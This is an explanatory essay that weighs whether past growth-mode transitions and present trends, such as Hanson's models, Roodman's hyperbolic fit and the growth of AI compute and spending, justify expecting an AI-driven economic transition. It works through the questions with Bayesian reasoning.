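# Do present signs of an intelligence explosion justify expecting a large economic transition?

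## What is the argument, and when is evidence independent?

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year, with interruptions, for generations. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers think it may soon grow many times faster, because machines will take over most work, including the work of designing better machines. Part of their case is that growth has sped up enormously at least twice before, so it could do so again. The rest is based on what can be observed now, such as the growth of computing power and the use of AI in AI research.

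### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and its pace is easier to grasp as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent, roughly what writers on this subject mean by "explosive" growth, it doubles in about 2.6 years.

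For most of human existence, the economy took many thousands of years to double. Farming, which began some ten thousand years ago, cut that to centuries, and the Industrial Revolution cut it to decades. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate, and a transition is a change to a mode many times faster. The economist Robin Hanson fits the whole record with a handful of growth modes. Some writers count the arrival of human foragers as an earlier transition, which is why writers refer to "two or three" transitions.

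In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) measures how much economic growth has sped up by how long humanity took to add enough production to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. This took about a million years in early prehistory and two centuries by 5000 BC. Today it takes ninety minutes. These figures overstate the speedup, because a large economy adds a given amount sooner than a small one growing at the same percentage rate. Doubling times avoid this problem because they depend only on the growth rate.

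### The intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might speed up their own improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast Vinge quotes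 in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. That forecast was wrong, but Good's argument does not depend on the date.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine may design a better successor while each further improvement is still harder than the last. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average and dies away if it produces fewer. If the returns on improving AI are below one, the process dies away too. With returns barely above one, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and with much higher returns a single system might improve itself very fast.

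An intelligence explosion now means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that years of progress happen in months or less. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes three forms this loop could take. AI could write better AI software, though each new model would take about three months to train. It could design better chips, which factories would need many months to produce in quantity. Or AI and robots could build the chip factories, which would take years.

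### Why fast AI progress need not mean fast growth

Good's argument is about the abilities of machines, not the size of the economy. Yudkowsky warns that predicting an intelligence explosion is different from predicting a general economic speedup, and either event could happen without the other.

Hanson's model of an economy of brain emulations, computer copies of human minds, has very fast growth without an intelligence explosion. Once computers can do skilled human work, a firm that wants more workers can buy more computers, and the economy doubles within months even if nobody is smarter than an ordinary human.

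The opposite case, in which a slow step limits the whole process, matters more here. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, three for design and seven for trials, and AI cuts the design time to zero. The drug still takes seven years, so the whole process is only about 1.4 times as fast. Economists associate this reasoning with William Baumol, who studied sectors where productivity hardly rises. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their models, slowly improving sectors can hold the economy to steady growth even when machines do nearly everything, and can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of new ideas.

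That is possible, and how far it applies depends on how easily people can replace the slow steps with fast ones. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments and find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labor, but they think high confidence is unwarranted. They leave open how strictly governments will regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks will limit production, how much superhuman ability is worth economically, and how fast automation can proceed.

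Where the loop runs also matters. An explosion confined to software could happen inside a few data centers while national output barely moved, but one that ran through chip factories, mines and robots would already be fast growth in part of the physical economy.

### A pattern in history and signs in the present

Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with the growth record but puts little weight on it, writing that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". He thus treats the growth record and the case about machine intelligence as separate strands of the argument, and readers soon began to argue about which one the conclusion depended on.

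In the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, hosted on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Katja Grace (2014) asked how likely another shift between growth modes is if nobody knows what causes the shifts, but two or three have happened and they look fairly regular. The question is hard to answer without knowing the cause. Grace notes in the opening post that people have proposed many causes of the Industrial Revolution, but none stands out as the sort of thing that happens only twice in history. A good explanation would also have to account for all the centuries in which no transition came.

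In another thread, a commenter called mvp9 argued that "true AI" might be so unlike earlier technologies that it was pointless to forecast its effects from all of human history. Grace replied that this would be right for someone who already knew AI to be that different, but that anyone unsure should look at how often other technologies had made a big difference. Grace said that many, such as writing, would have seemed transformative beforehand but appeared to have done little for economic growth.

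Paul Christiano, who later became known for work on training AI from human feedback, then offered three lines of argument:

- Automating the process of automation looks, from the inside, as if it could lead to explosive growth.
- Many simple models of endogenous growth, in which technical progress comes from activity within the economy, predict explosive growth at a finite date if one takes them seriously.
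- A straightforward extrapolation of past growth points to explosive growth in the 21st century, unless the slowdown of recent decades is permanent.

Christiano granted that one might object to any of these arguments alone, but found them compelling together, at least for the claim that people should take the possibility seriously. mvp9 accepted a stronger conclusion, that explosive growth was very likely, but rejected most of the reasoning, saying that automating automation, "or something like it", was a much better argument than the other two. Grace asked mvp9 to elaborate, but mvp9 did not do so in the thread.

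The argument from growth models depends on the argument from automation. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, describes the loop behind these models: more ideas lead to more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. In these models, growth can become infinite in a finite time. If an economy takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, and so on, it completes infinitely many doublings in 2,000 years. Models with this loop fit the long-run historical record well, but the loop broke around 1880, when richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra children. For explosive growth to return, something has to replace the extra people, and the obvious candidate is machines that do the work people do.

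*The limits to explosive growth*, a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces projections of explosive growth to the AK model. In its simplest form, output equals A times K, where K is the stock of capital and A is the level of technology. Doubling the machines doubles the output, with no diminishing returns. If a society reinvests a fixed share s of its output, capital grows at the rate s times A. That rate is constant as long as A is, so machines that build machines produce steady exponential growth, possibly very fast. For growth to keep accelerating, A must rise too, and AI research could raise it.

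mvp9's ranking has some merit. Automating automation is a mechanism that people can look for today, whereas the other two lines of argument rely on the same growth record and so may not be independent of each other. But nobody has yet seen a fully automated economy, or even a fully automated research field, so a mechanism that looks powerful may still run into an unforeseen bottleneck.

### Weighing a sign

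Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to say how much a sign is worth. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a positive medical test, it is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states that evidence supports a hypothesis only if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

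If a sign's appearance would count as evidence for a transition, its absence by now must count as evidence against one. For example, someone might start with a 10 percent probability of a transition within twenty years. Suppose a sign has an 80 percent chance of appearing by now if a transition is near and a 20 percent chance if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the sign appears, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent. If it does not appear, the likelihood ratio is 20/80, or one quarter, and the probability falls to under 3 percent.

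Some signs would probably appear whether or not a transition is near. Computers have been getting faster for decades, and most people who expect no transition expect this to continue. Suppose the probability of faster computers next year is 95 percent if a transition is near and 90 percent if it is not. The ratio is 1.06, which raises the 10 percent to only 10.5 percent. This is true however impressive the new computers are, and even though a transition might be impossible without them. A more specific observation can be stronger evidence, such as computing power growing at a particular rate that skeptics had thought out of reach.

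News about AI progress can also raise the probability of a transition only so far, because AI progress may not lead to growth. Suppose our forecaster gives a transition a 50 percent chance if an intelligence explosion happens and 2 percent if it does not, and begins with a 20 percent chance of an explosion. The probability of a transition is then about 12 percent. Strong news from AI laboratories might raise the chance of an explosion to 80 percent, which raises the probability of a transition to about 40 percent. But if the news bears only on AI progress, it cannot raise that probability above 50 percent. To go higher, the forecaster needs evidence about the drug trials, the power plants and the regulators.

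### When two signs count as two

With several signs the temptation is to multiply their likelihood ratios. This is correct when the signs are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one of them tells us nothing about the other. In symbols, for signs E₁ and E₂ and hypothesis H:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same must hold when H is false. Two signs with a ratio of 4 each then have a joint ratio of 16, and the forecaster who began at 10 percent ends at 64.

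If the second sign repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same test result, the joint ratio stays at 4 and the forecaster's probability stays at 31 percent. Most real cases lie between repetition and independence. Suppose that, once the first sign has appeared, the second has a 90 percent chance of appearing if a transition is near and a 60 percent chance if it is not. The second sign then multiplies the joint ratio by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 40 percent.

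The signs need to be independent only conditionally, that is, given whether or not a transition is coming. Two good tests for the same disease will tend to agree across a population because both respond to the disease, and that agreement is no reason to discount either of them. But if they tend to give false positives for the same healthy people, something other than the disease is triggering both. An investment boom could similarly raise chip sales, electricity demand and AI test scores together, whether or not a transition was coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that the outcomes of distinct experiments will usually be independent given a hypothesis. Scientists can design their experiments to make this true, but nobody designed the trends in AI and the economy, so we can't assume it of them.

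History and present signs have different places in this calculation. Past transitions can help to fix the starting odds, much as the frequency of a disease does for a doctor before any test. A present sign is a ground of its own if it would shift the odds by the same factor for a person who thought the historical pattern was a coincidence. Judging the whole argument then means answering several questions:

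- How probable is another transition on the record alone, when its causes are unknown?
- Which of today's trends would look much the same in a world where growth stays ordinary?
- How much of AI research does AI already do, and would progress speed up or fade if it did all of it?
- If AI progress is accelerating, how soon could anyone tell?
- What stands between more capable AI and a faster-growing economy, and has any of it begun to give way?
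- How often have people seen similar signs before, and what came of them?
- Which of the signs share a cause, and how much is left once we stop counting that cause twice?

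## How much can two or three past transitions tell us?

Any estimate of the chance of another transition based on the growth record alone depends on how one interprets that record. Some economists see long periods of steady growth with large jumps between them. Others see one continuous acceleration, with farming and industry as small departures from the trend. Economists still hold both views because the figures for most of the period are rough guesses.

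### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the past two million years as a succession of exponential growth modes, which the paper labels hunting, farming and industry. Hanson started from a history of world product, the value of everything the world produces, that the economic historian Brad De Long compiled in 1998. De Long estimated early world product from population because no one recorded it at the time. Most people in the past lived near subsistence, so total output was roughly the population times a subsistence income. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two newer population estimates, about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 data points.

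Hanson's draft of May 2000 fits two models to it. The first is a sum of exponentials:

world product = a₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term stands for one mode, with its own starting size a and doubling time T. A fast-growing term can be too small to notice for a very long time and then overtake everything else. The economist Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that, taken literally, this means the growth behind every economic revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. Hanson needed four terms to get a good fit, with an average error of 1.8 percent. He could not match one of them, which had a doubling time of 58 years, to any recognizable era. It seemed only to make the arrival of industry more gradual.

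The second model deals with that problem by combining modes in a different way. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, and the CES combination of two modes x and y is:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum again. If a is very large, total output follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is sudden. If a is close to zero, the switch takes a very long time. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labor, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better farm technology. Three modes were now enough, with an average error of 1.7 percent.

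| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world product | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 140 |

To get the figure for hunting, Hanson compares it with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. He uses brain growth as a stand-in for an earlier growth mode, and admits that it is not obviously growth in world product.

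The bottom row looks strange, because industry did not begin in 2020 and the world economy has never doubled in six years. Both numbers follow from the model's very gradual transition, in which the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020 and the old one holds down the total until then. When the two contributions are equal, the formula puts total growth halfway between the two rates, at about 5.5 percent a year, or a doubling time of 12 to 13 years. According to Roodman, world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Some of the difference comes from the data, since De Long added an extra factor of four to growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. But that is only about 0.7 percent a year, so the economy still seems to be growing more slowly than the model predicts.

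### The date and speed of a next mode

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three past speedups gives a new doubling time of 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the precision depends on the choice of model. The sum of four exponentials fits nearly as well and gives doubling times from 18 days to four years, because the unexplained 58-year term counts as a mode in that model.

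The date of the next transition is harder to estimate. If industry lasts for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed before Hanson's draft appeared. Hanson also tried counting only the doublings after a mode becomes dominant, which moves the dates to 2067 and 2075. A comparison with brain growth gives 2072 by the first count and 2120 by the second.

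Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and projecting world product for 2000. World product actually grew by a factor of 37 over the century. The sum of exponentials gave 35, and the CES model, which Hanson prefers, gave 22. With the shorter data, the CES model gave almost the same new doubling time as with the full data, 6.4 years, but it put the transition at 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

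The draft also describes a possible transition in which a growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first has a noticeable effect in 2041. It would raise that year's growth rate by about 6 percent of its usual value, for example from 4 percent to 4.24 percent. The year before, it would have raised growth by under 0.4 percent of its usual value. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If this is right, national accounts would give very little warning.

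As Hanson revised his forecast, he predicted faster growth but made a more cautious claim, and the cautious wording fits the evidence better. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In April 2000, Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, described the revised paper as predicting an economic "singularity". The May draft gives a doubling time measured in weeks and concludes that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The December abstract gives a doubling time in days, but says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode "might appear". The December summary, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, replaces "will likely see" with "could see".

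### One accelerating curve

The hyperbolic reading replaces the sequence of modes with a single rule, that a bigger economy grows faster. If y is world product, then:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. If B is 0.55, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, about 1.46, so each doubling takes roughly two thirds as long as the one before. An economy growing at rate g has 1/(B × g) years left before the curve reaches infinity.

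Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this rule to world population in 1960. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer extended the population series back a million years and estimated B at 1.22. Roodman used world product since 10,000 BC and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that each doubling of the world economy multiplied the amount it added per year by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, which corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75. The three estimates of B are not independent, since they start from much the same ancient figures.

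In the theory behind the rule, more people produce more ideas, which raise output, which in turn supports more people. Roodman generalizes this loop to an economy that has technology, capital, population and education and reinvests some of its output in each. Such an economy almost never grows steadily. It either decays or explodes, and a small starting difference can decide which. Roodman simulated two economies that were identical except that three of the four inputs began at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800, while the second never got out of poverty. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because they assume that something, usually population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model.

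Roodman then added random shocks, so that an epidemic or a change of climate could delay progress by centuries and the delay would carry forward into later growth. Even with these shocks, the fitted model makes an explosion practically certain, with a median date of 2047 and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that it never happens. Roodman does not take this literally, because infinite output is physically impossible, but offers two readings of the result. One is that output is heading toward a great increase, with AI as the most plausible cause, and the other is that the economy could collapse. On either reading, the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look.

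The 2047 date also suggests a flaw in the fitted curve. With B at 0.55 and growth of 3 percent a year in 2019, the simple formula reaches infinity about 60 years later, around 2080. To get there three decades earlier, the curve must already be growing much faster than the real economy.

The model fits some other periods poorly too. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, it gave a probability of about 10 percent to world product being as high as it was in 1820, so the Industrial Revolution was somewhat more abrupt than the model predicted. One result at the 10 percent level is weak evidence, but the model also has trouble with the slow growth of the first millennium AD. Ege Erdil argues in *The lost millennium* that growth was so slow in those centuries that anyone who believes in a hyperbolic curve with random disturbances has to say humanity got "very unlucky". Growth has also not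 accelerated since about 1900. Roodman responds in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account for Coefficient Giving, that history has seen other slowdowns and that each ended in a burst of innovation. That may be so, but if every long slowdown is attributed to bad luck, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the curve.

Hanson's models have much smaller errors. In the May draft, the best hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in 2004 and is off by 10 percent on average, while the exponential modes are off by less than 2 percent. But four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, a size and a rate for each, while a hyperbola has three. A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better. In the comments on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman also objects that any curve fits any data if the author can attribute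 the differences to error. Comparing two curves requires stating what the errors should look like, for example that they are independent of each other, and then checking whether they do. Roodman finds that Kremer did this and that Hanson and nearly everyone else did not.

In the same discussion, Roodman grants that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic" but doubts that this makes an explosion less likely. If each growth mode is over a hundred times faster than the last and brings a similar number of doublings, the mode after next could arrive within days of the next one. Hanson expects the economy to reach physical limits within a few decades at most. Both accounts imply growth far beyond any on record, and they differ mainly on whether there would be signs of acceleration beforehand.

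### How good the ancient figures are

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that the data can support either curve. Garfinkel tests and rejects the claim that the growth rate has been proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1). Roodman objects that this leaves the main question open, because any B above zero also leads to an explosion. That is a fair criticism of the test, but Garfinkel has broader doubts about the data. Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth is that growth under farming followed no simple pattern and only stayed below some ceiling. Another possibility is that growth slowed within each era until some breakthrough revived it. In either case, the 909-year doubling time would be an average over very different centuries, and there would be no constant rate that a new mode could exceed by a factor of a hundred.

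The sources partly support this pessimism. One of Hanson's two early population figures, half a million people around 750,000 BC, comes from a calculation that the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss published in 1984. Roodman multiplied the population density in that paper by the inhabited area and got 9.65 million. When Roodman asked him about this, Weiss quickly assumed that the paper contained an error. Roodman's own series implies only about 4 million people in 10,000 BC. Starting from 9.65 million, the population would have fallen by more than half by then instead of growing about eightfold. Hanson's other early figure comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population that modern people descend from, which could be much smaller than the number of people alive at the time.

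The income figures are no more reliable. De Long estimated ancient incomes from the relationship between income and population growth from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. His estimates show average income rising from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly over the same period, from $467 to $453.

Published population series rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but that is partly because they are not independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison drew heavily on one atlas, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, for everything before 1500. Kremer, De Long, Hanson and Roodman all use figures from the same atlas. A database that climate modelers use puts the uncertainty at 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for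 AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Hanson concedes in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* that the data for foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

Errors of this size don't change the fact that growth is far faster today than it was under farming, and was far faster under farming than before it. But the figures are too rough to show whether growth was already speeding up for centuries before 1750, which would support the hyperbolic reading, or held steady, which would support Hanson's.

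### Additive growth

The economists Jones, López-Salido and Philippon presented evidence in 2026 that productivity growth is additive, meaning that productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity stands at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2 percent now but by only 1 percent in fifty years, when it has reached 200. In Roodman's equation, with productivity in place of world product, additive growth corresponds to B = −1, exponential growth to B = 0, and hyperbolic growth to any B above zero.

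The default forecast is then a slow decline in growth rates. Anyone who extends the hyperbolic curve has to explain why productivity, which is supposed to drive the acceleration, does not even sustain a constant percentage growth rate.

But additive growth by one fixed amount a year cannot describe the whole record. If productivity is 100 now and had always risen by 2 units a year, it would have been zero fifty years ago, so the yearly gain must have been much smaller in the past. Recent history is also some evidence against a fixed amount. Roodman reports that American income per head has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, which multiplies it by about 29 over two centuries. If all of that growth had come from equal yearly additions, the percentage growth rate would have fallen by the same factor. So either the additions have grown, or other things, such as more machines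 and schooling, have kept income growing steadily while the percentage growth rate of productivity fell.

A transition is still possible on this account. It would be a large jump in the yearly gain, and modern productivity data can't show how often to expect one.

### A calculation from two completed modes

Barnett models transitions as randomly timed. The following calculation is only an illustration of how much we can learn about random transitions from so few cases. Hanson counts 8.9 doublings of world product during hunting, 7.6 during farming, and 9.2 during industry up to 2000. The economy has doubled about once since then, which brings industry's total to about 10. That makes two transitions in about 26.5 doublings.

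Suppose that each doubling brings the same small chance of a transition, at an unknown rate λ. The probability of seeing this record is then proportional to λ² × e^(−26.5λ). We also need a prior, a starting opinion about λ. A scale-free prior, proportional to 1/λ, treats a rate between 0.001 and 0.01 as no more or less likely than one between 0.01 and 0.1. Multiplying the two and averaging over all values of λ gives:

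chance of no transition in the next d doublings = (26.5 / (26.5 + d))²

The chance of a transition is about 7 percent within one doubling of the economy and 19 percent within three. It reaches 50 percent only after 11 doublings, which take about 250 years at 3 percent growth.

If the lengths of modes instead follow a bell curve around a typical length, the next mode is overdue, because industry has already lasted longer than the 8.25 doublings that the two completed modes averaged. With only two cases, the typical length and the spread are both very uncertain. A standard calculation that allows for this gives a 32 percent chance of a transition within one doubling and a 59 percent chance within three.

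The same three numbers thus give 7 percent or 32 percent, depending on an assumption that can't be tested with them. Industry has already outlasted both earlier modes, but this is only mild evidence against regularity, because even if lengths are regular, a third mode would reach 10 doublings about 18 percent of the time.

The doubling counts are also uncertain. De Long's allowance for better goods accounts for about two of industry's 10 doublings, and Roodman points out that goods also improved before 1800, when De Long made no such allowance. Without it, industry has had about 8 doublings and is no longer overdue, while the random model's estimate rises only from 7 to 8 percent. Adding brain growth as a third completed mode, with 16 doublings, leaves the original estimate at 7 percent but does more to weaken the idea that modes last a regular number of doublings, since they would then range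 from 7.6 to 16.

### The centuries without a transition

The random model counts the thousands of centuries that passed without a transition as well as the transitions themselves. But it measures that time in doublings rather than years, so the nearly seven thousand years of farming count for less than the few centuries of industry. If the chance of a transition were instead constant per year, two transitions in two million years would make another one within the next twenty years almost impossible.

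On the other hand, Hanson suggests that the number of chances to discover a new mode might be proportional to the size of the economy. In an economy that grows exponentially, each doubling produces about as much as all earlier periods combined, so the next doubling would bring about as many chances as all of history so far. The table compares these assumptions, using the same prior for each of the random ones.

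| Assumption | Chance within one doubling | Chance within three | How the past transitions fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance per year | 0.002% | 0.006% | Both fall in the last 0.4% of the time |
| Constant chance per doubling | 7% | 19% | Spread fairly evenly |
| Constant chance per unit of output | 75% | 98% | Both fall in the first tenth of all output |
| Regular mode length | 32% | 59% | Industry has outlasted both earlier modes |

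The right-hand column shows that the long periods without a transition are also evidence. If transitions came at a constant rate per year, the chance that both would fall so late would be about 1 in 80,000. Whatever produces transitions has evidently become more frequent, so the long wait before farming is a poor reason to think a transition unlikely now. The lack of a transition since the Industrial Revolution counts against the opposite extreme, that the chance of a transition rises with output. Under that assumption, the chance of two early transitions and then none would be about 1 in 100.

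Counting in doublings comes out best, but the comparison is unfair because Hanson chose doublings after looking at the data, since they made the modes look alike. With so few modes, it is not hard to find some measure that does. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* calls the changes in growth rate "remarkably consistent", each by a factor of 150 to 300. That regularity rests on two changes in economic growth and one comparison with animal brains. Two of the three involve the hunting mode, for which the population figures are doubtful.

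### Whether the pattern carries over

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the next transition will come from the same process as the last ones. Cold Takes considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed. Hanson's own explanation is that a faster mode may need an economy of a certain size or density, or some technology that is still too expensive. That would explain the delay before each transition, but it doesn't show whether another mode exists. Farming and industry may have arisen through separate strokes of luck, in which case the time between them is no evidence about a third transition.

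Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that the two transitions shared a cause that still operates, and almost no chance of another transition otherwise, should cut the 7 percent estimate to about 3.5 percent. The doubt shouldn't reduce it to zero, because people before the earlier transitions couldn't have named a cause either, and a farmer in 1700 who dismissed faster growth for that reason would have been wrong.

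Hanson's growth modes don't include a mechanism that we could check. The hyperbolic reading does include one, in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas support more people, but Open Philanthropy notes that this loop stopped around 1880. Extending the old curve to 2047 assumes that something will restart the loop, and the growth record doesn't show whether machines can.

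## Does the growth of computing power point to a transition?

Economic growth once accelerated because there were more people. If machines are to take over that role, they will run on computer chips, and the supply of chips for AI is growing far faster than the economy. People who expect a transition and people who don't mostly agree on the figures but disagree about how to interpret them.

### How fast computing is growing

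Language models learn from text through training, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The term "compute" refers to both this arithmetic and the hardware that does it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the growth of training compute for the largest language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and has grown by a factor of about 10,000 in total.

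The overall supply of compute grows more slowly. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy chips. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

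AI chips also provide more computing power per dollar than they used to. In another analysis, Epoch AI divided the computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Most of the gain came after the middle of 2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips; before then, the rate was only 6 percent a year.

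A longer series may be a better guide to the next decade. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32 percent a year. Some of that growth came from using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Common number formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so little is left to gain from shrinking them further.

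Better algorithms reduce the amount of arithmetic needed for a given result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates this effect from prices. It finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Excluding the effects of competition between sellers and cheaper hardware leaves an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold gain a year, and with a figure of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three figures are close, but Amodei's is explicitly a guess.

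### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The cost of the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. If each dollar also buys 49 percent more computing each year, the two factors multiply to about 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in training compute. The same arithmetic works for the total supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that capital spending by five technology companies has grown 70 percent a year since early 2023, and multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives annual growth by a factor of about 2.5.

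Most of the growth in computing comes from bigger budgets, which can't keep growing this fast forever. Spending that grows by 70 percent a year in an economy that grows by 3 percent takes a larger share of that economy every year. Growth from falling prices doesn't have this limit, because a company with a fixed budget can buy more computing every year for as long as engineers keep improving the chips.

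| Quantity | Growth per year now | If budgets stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5× | about 1.5× |
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5× | about 1.5× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 3× | 3× or less |
| Training compute × algorithmic efficiency | about 15× | about 4.5× or less |

The last column is a rough calculation from the same figures. Algorithmic progress might slow as well, because researchers need compute to test new ideas.

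AI capital spending is already a large share of the economy. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI capital spending by all companies will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output.

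If AI spending kept growing by 70 percent a year, it would reach about 7 percent of world output in 2030. By comparison, American railroad investment peaked at about 6 percent of the US economy in the 1880s, according to an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky cited in the newsletter Understanding AI (2025). Growth in AI spending therefore has to slow within a few years, unless AI investment reaches a larger share of the world economy than railroad investment ever did of the American one.

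### A small sector growing at the future rate

Hanson's growth modes provide the best argument for treating these trends as evidence of a transition. If total output is a combination of modes, the next mode should exist as a small sector well before it is visible in the total, already growing at about the rate the whole economy will later reach. Hanson finds traces of this before earlier transitions. Populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming became dominant. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product was doubling about once a century. Hanson treats the journals as only weak evidence that science drives the industrial mode.

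A worked example shows why such a sector is easy to miss. Suppose it makes up 1 percent of output and grows by 50 percent a year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total growth is the weighted average:

0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 3% ≈ 3.5%

Few people would notice the extra half a percent. But the sector's share keeps rising, and a little over six years later it is 10 percent of output:

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 3% = 7.7%

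After about twelve years, the sector makes up half the economy, and total growth is over 26 percent. Six years before the example starts, the sector was about 0.1 percent of output and added less than 0.05 percentage points to growth. If a transition works like this, normal growth today is weak evidence against one within fifteen years.

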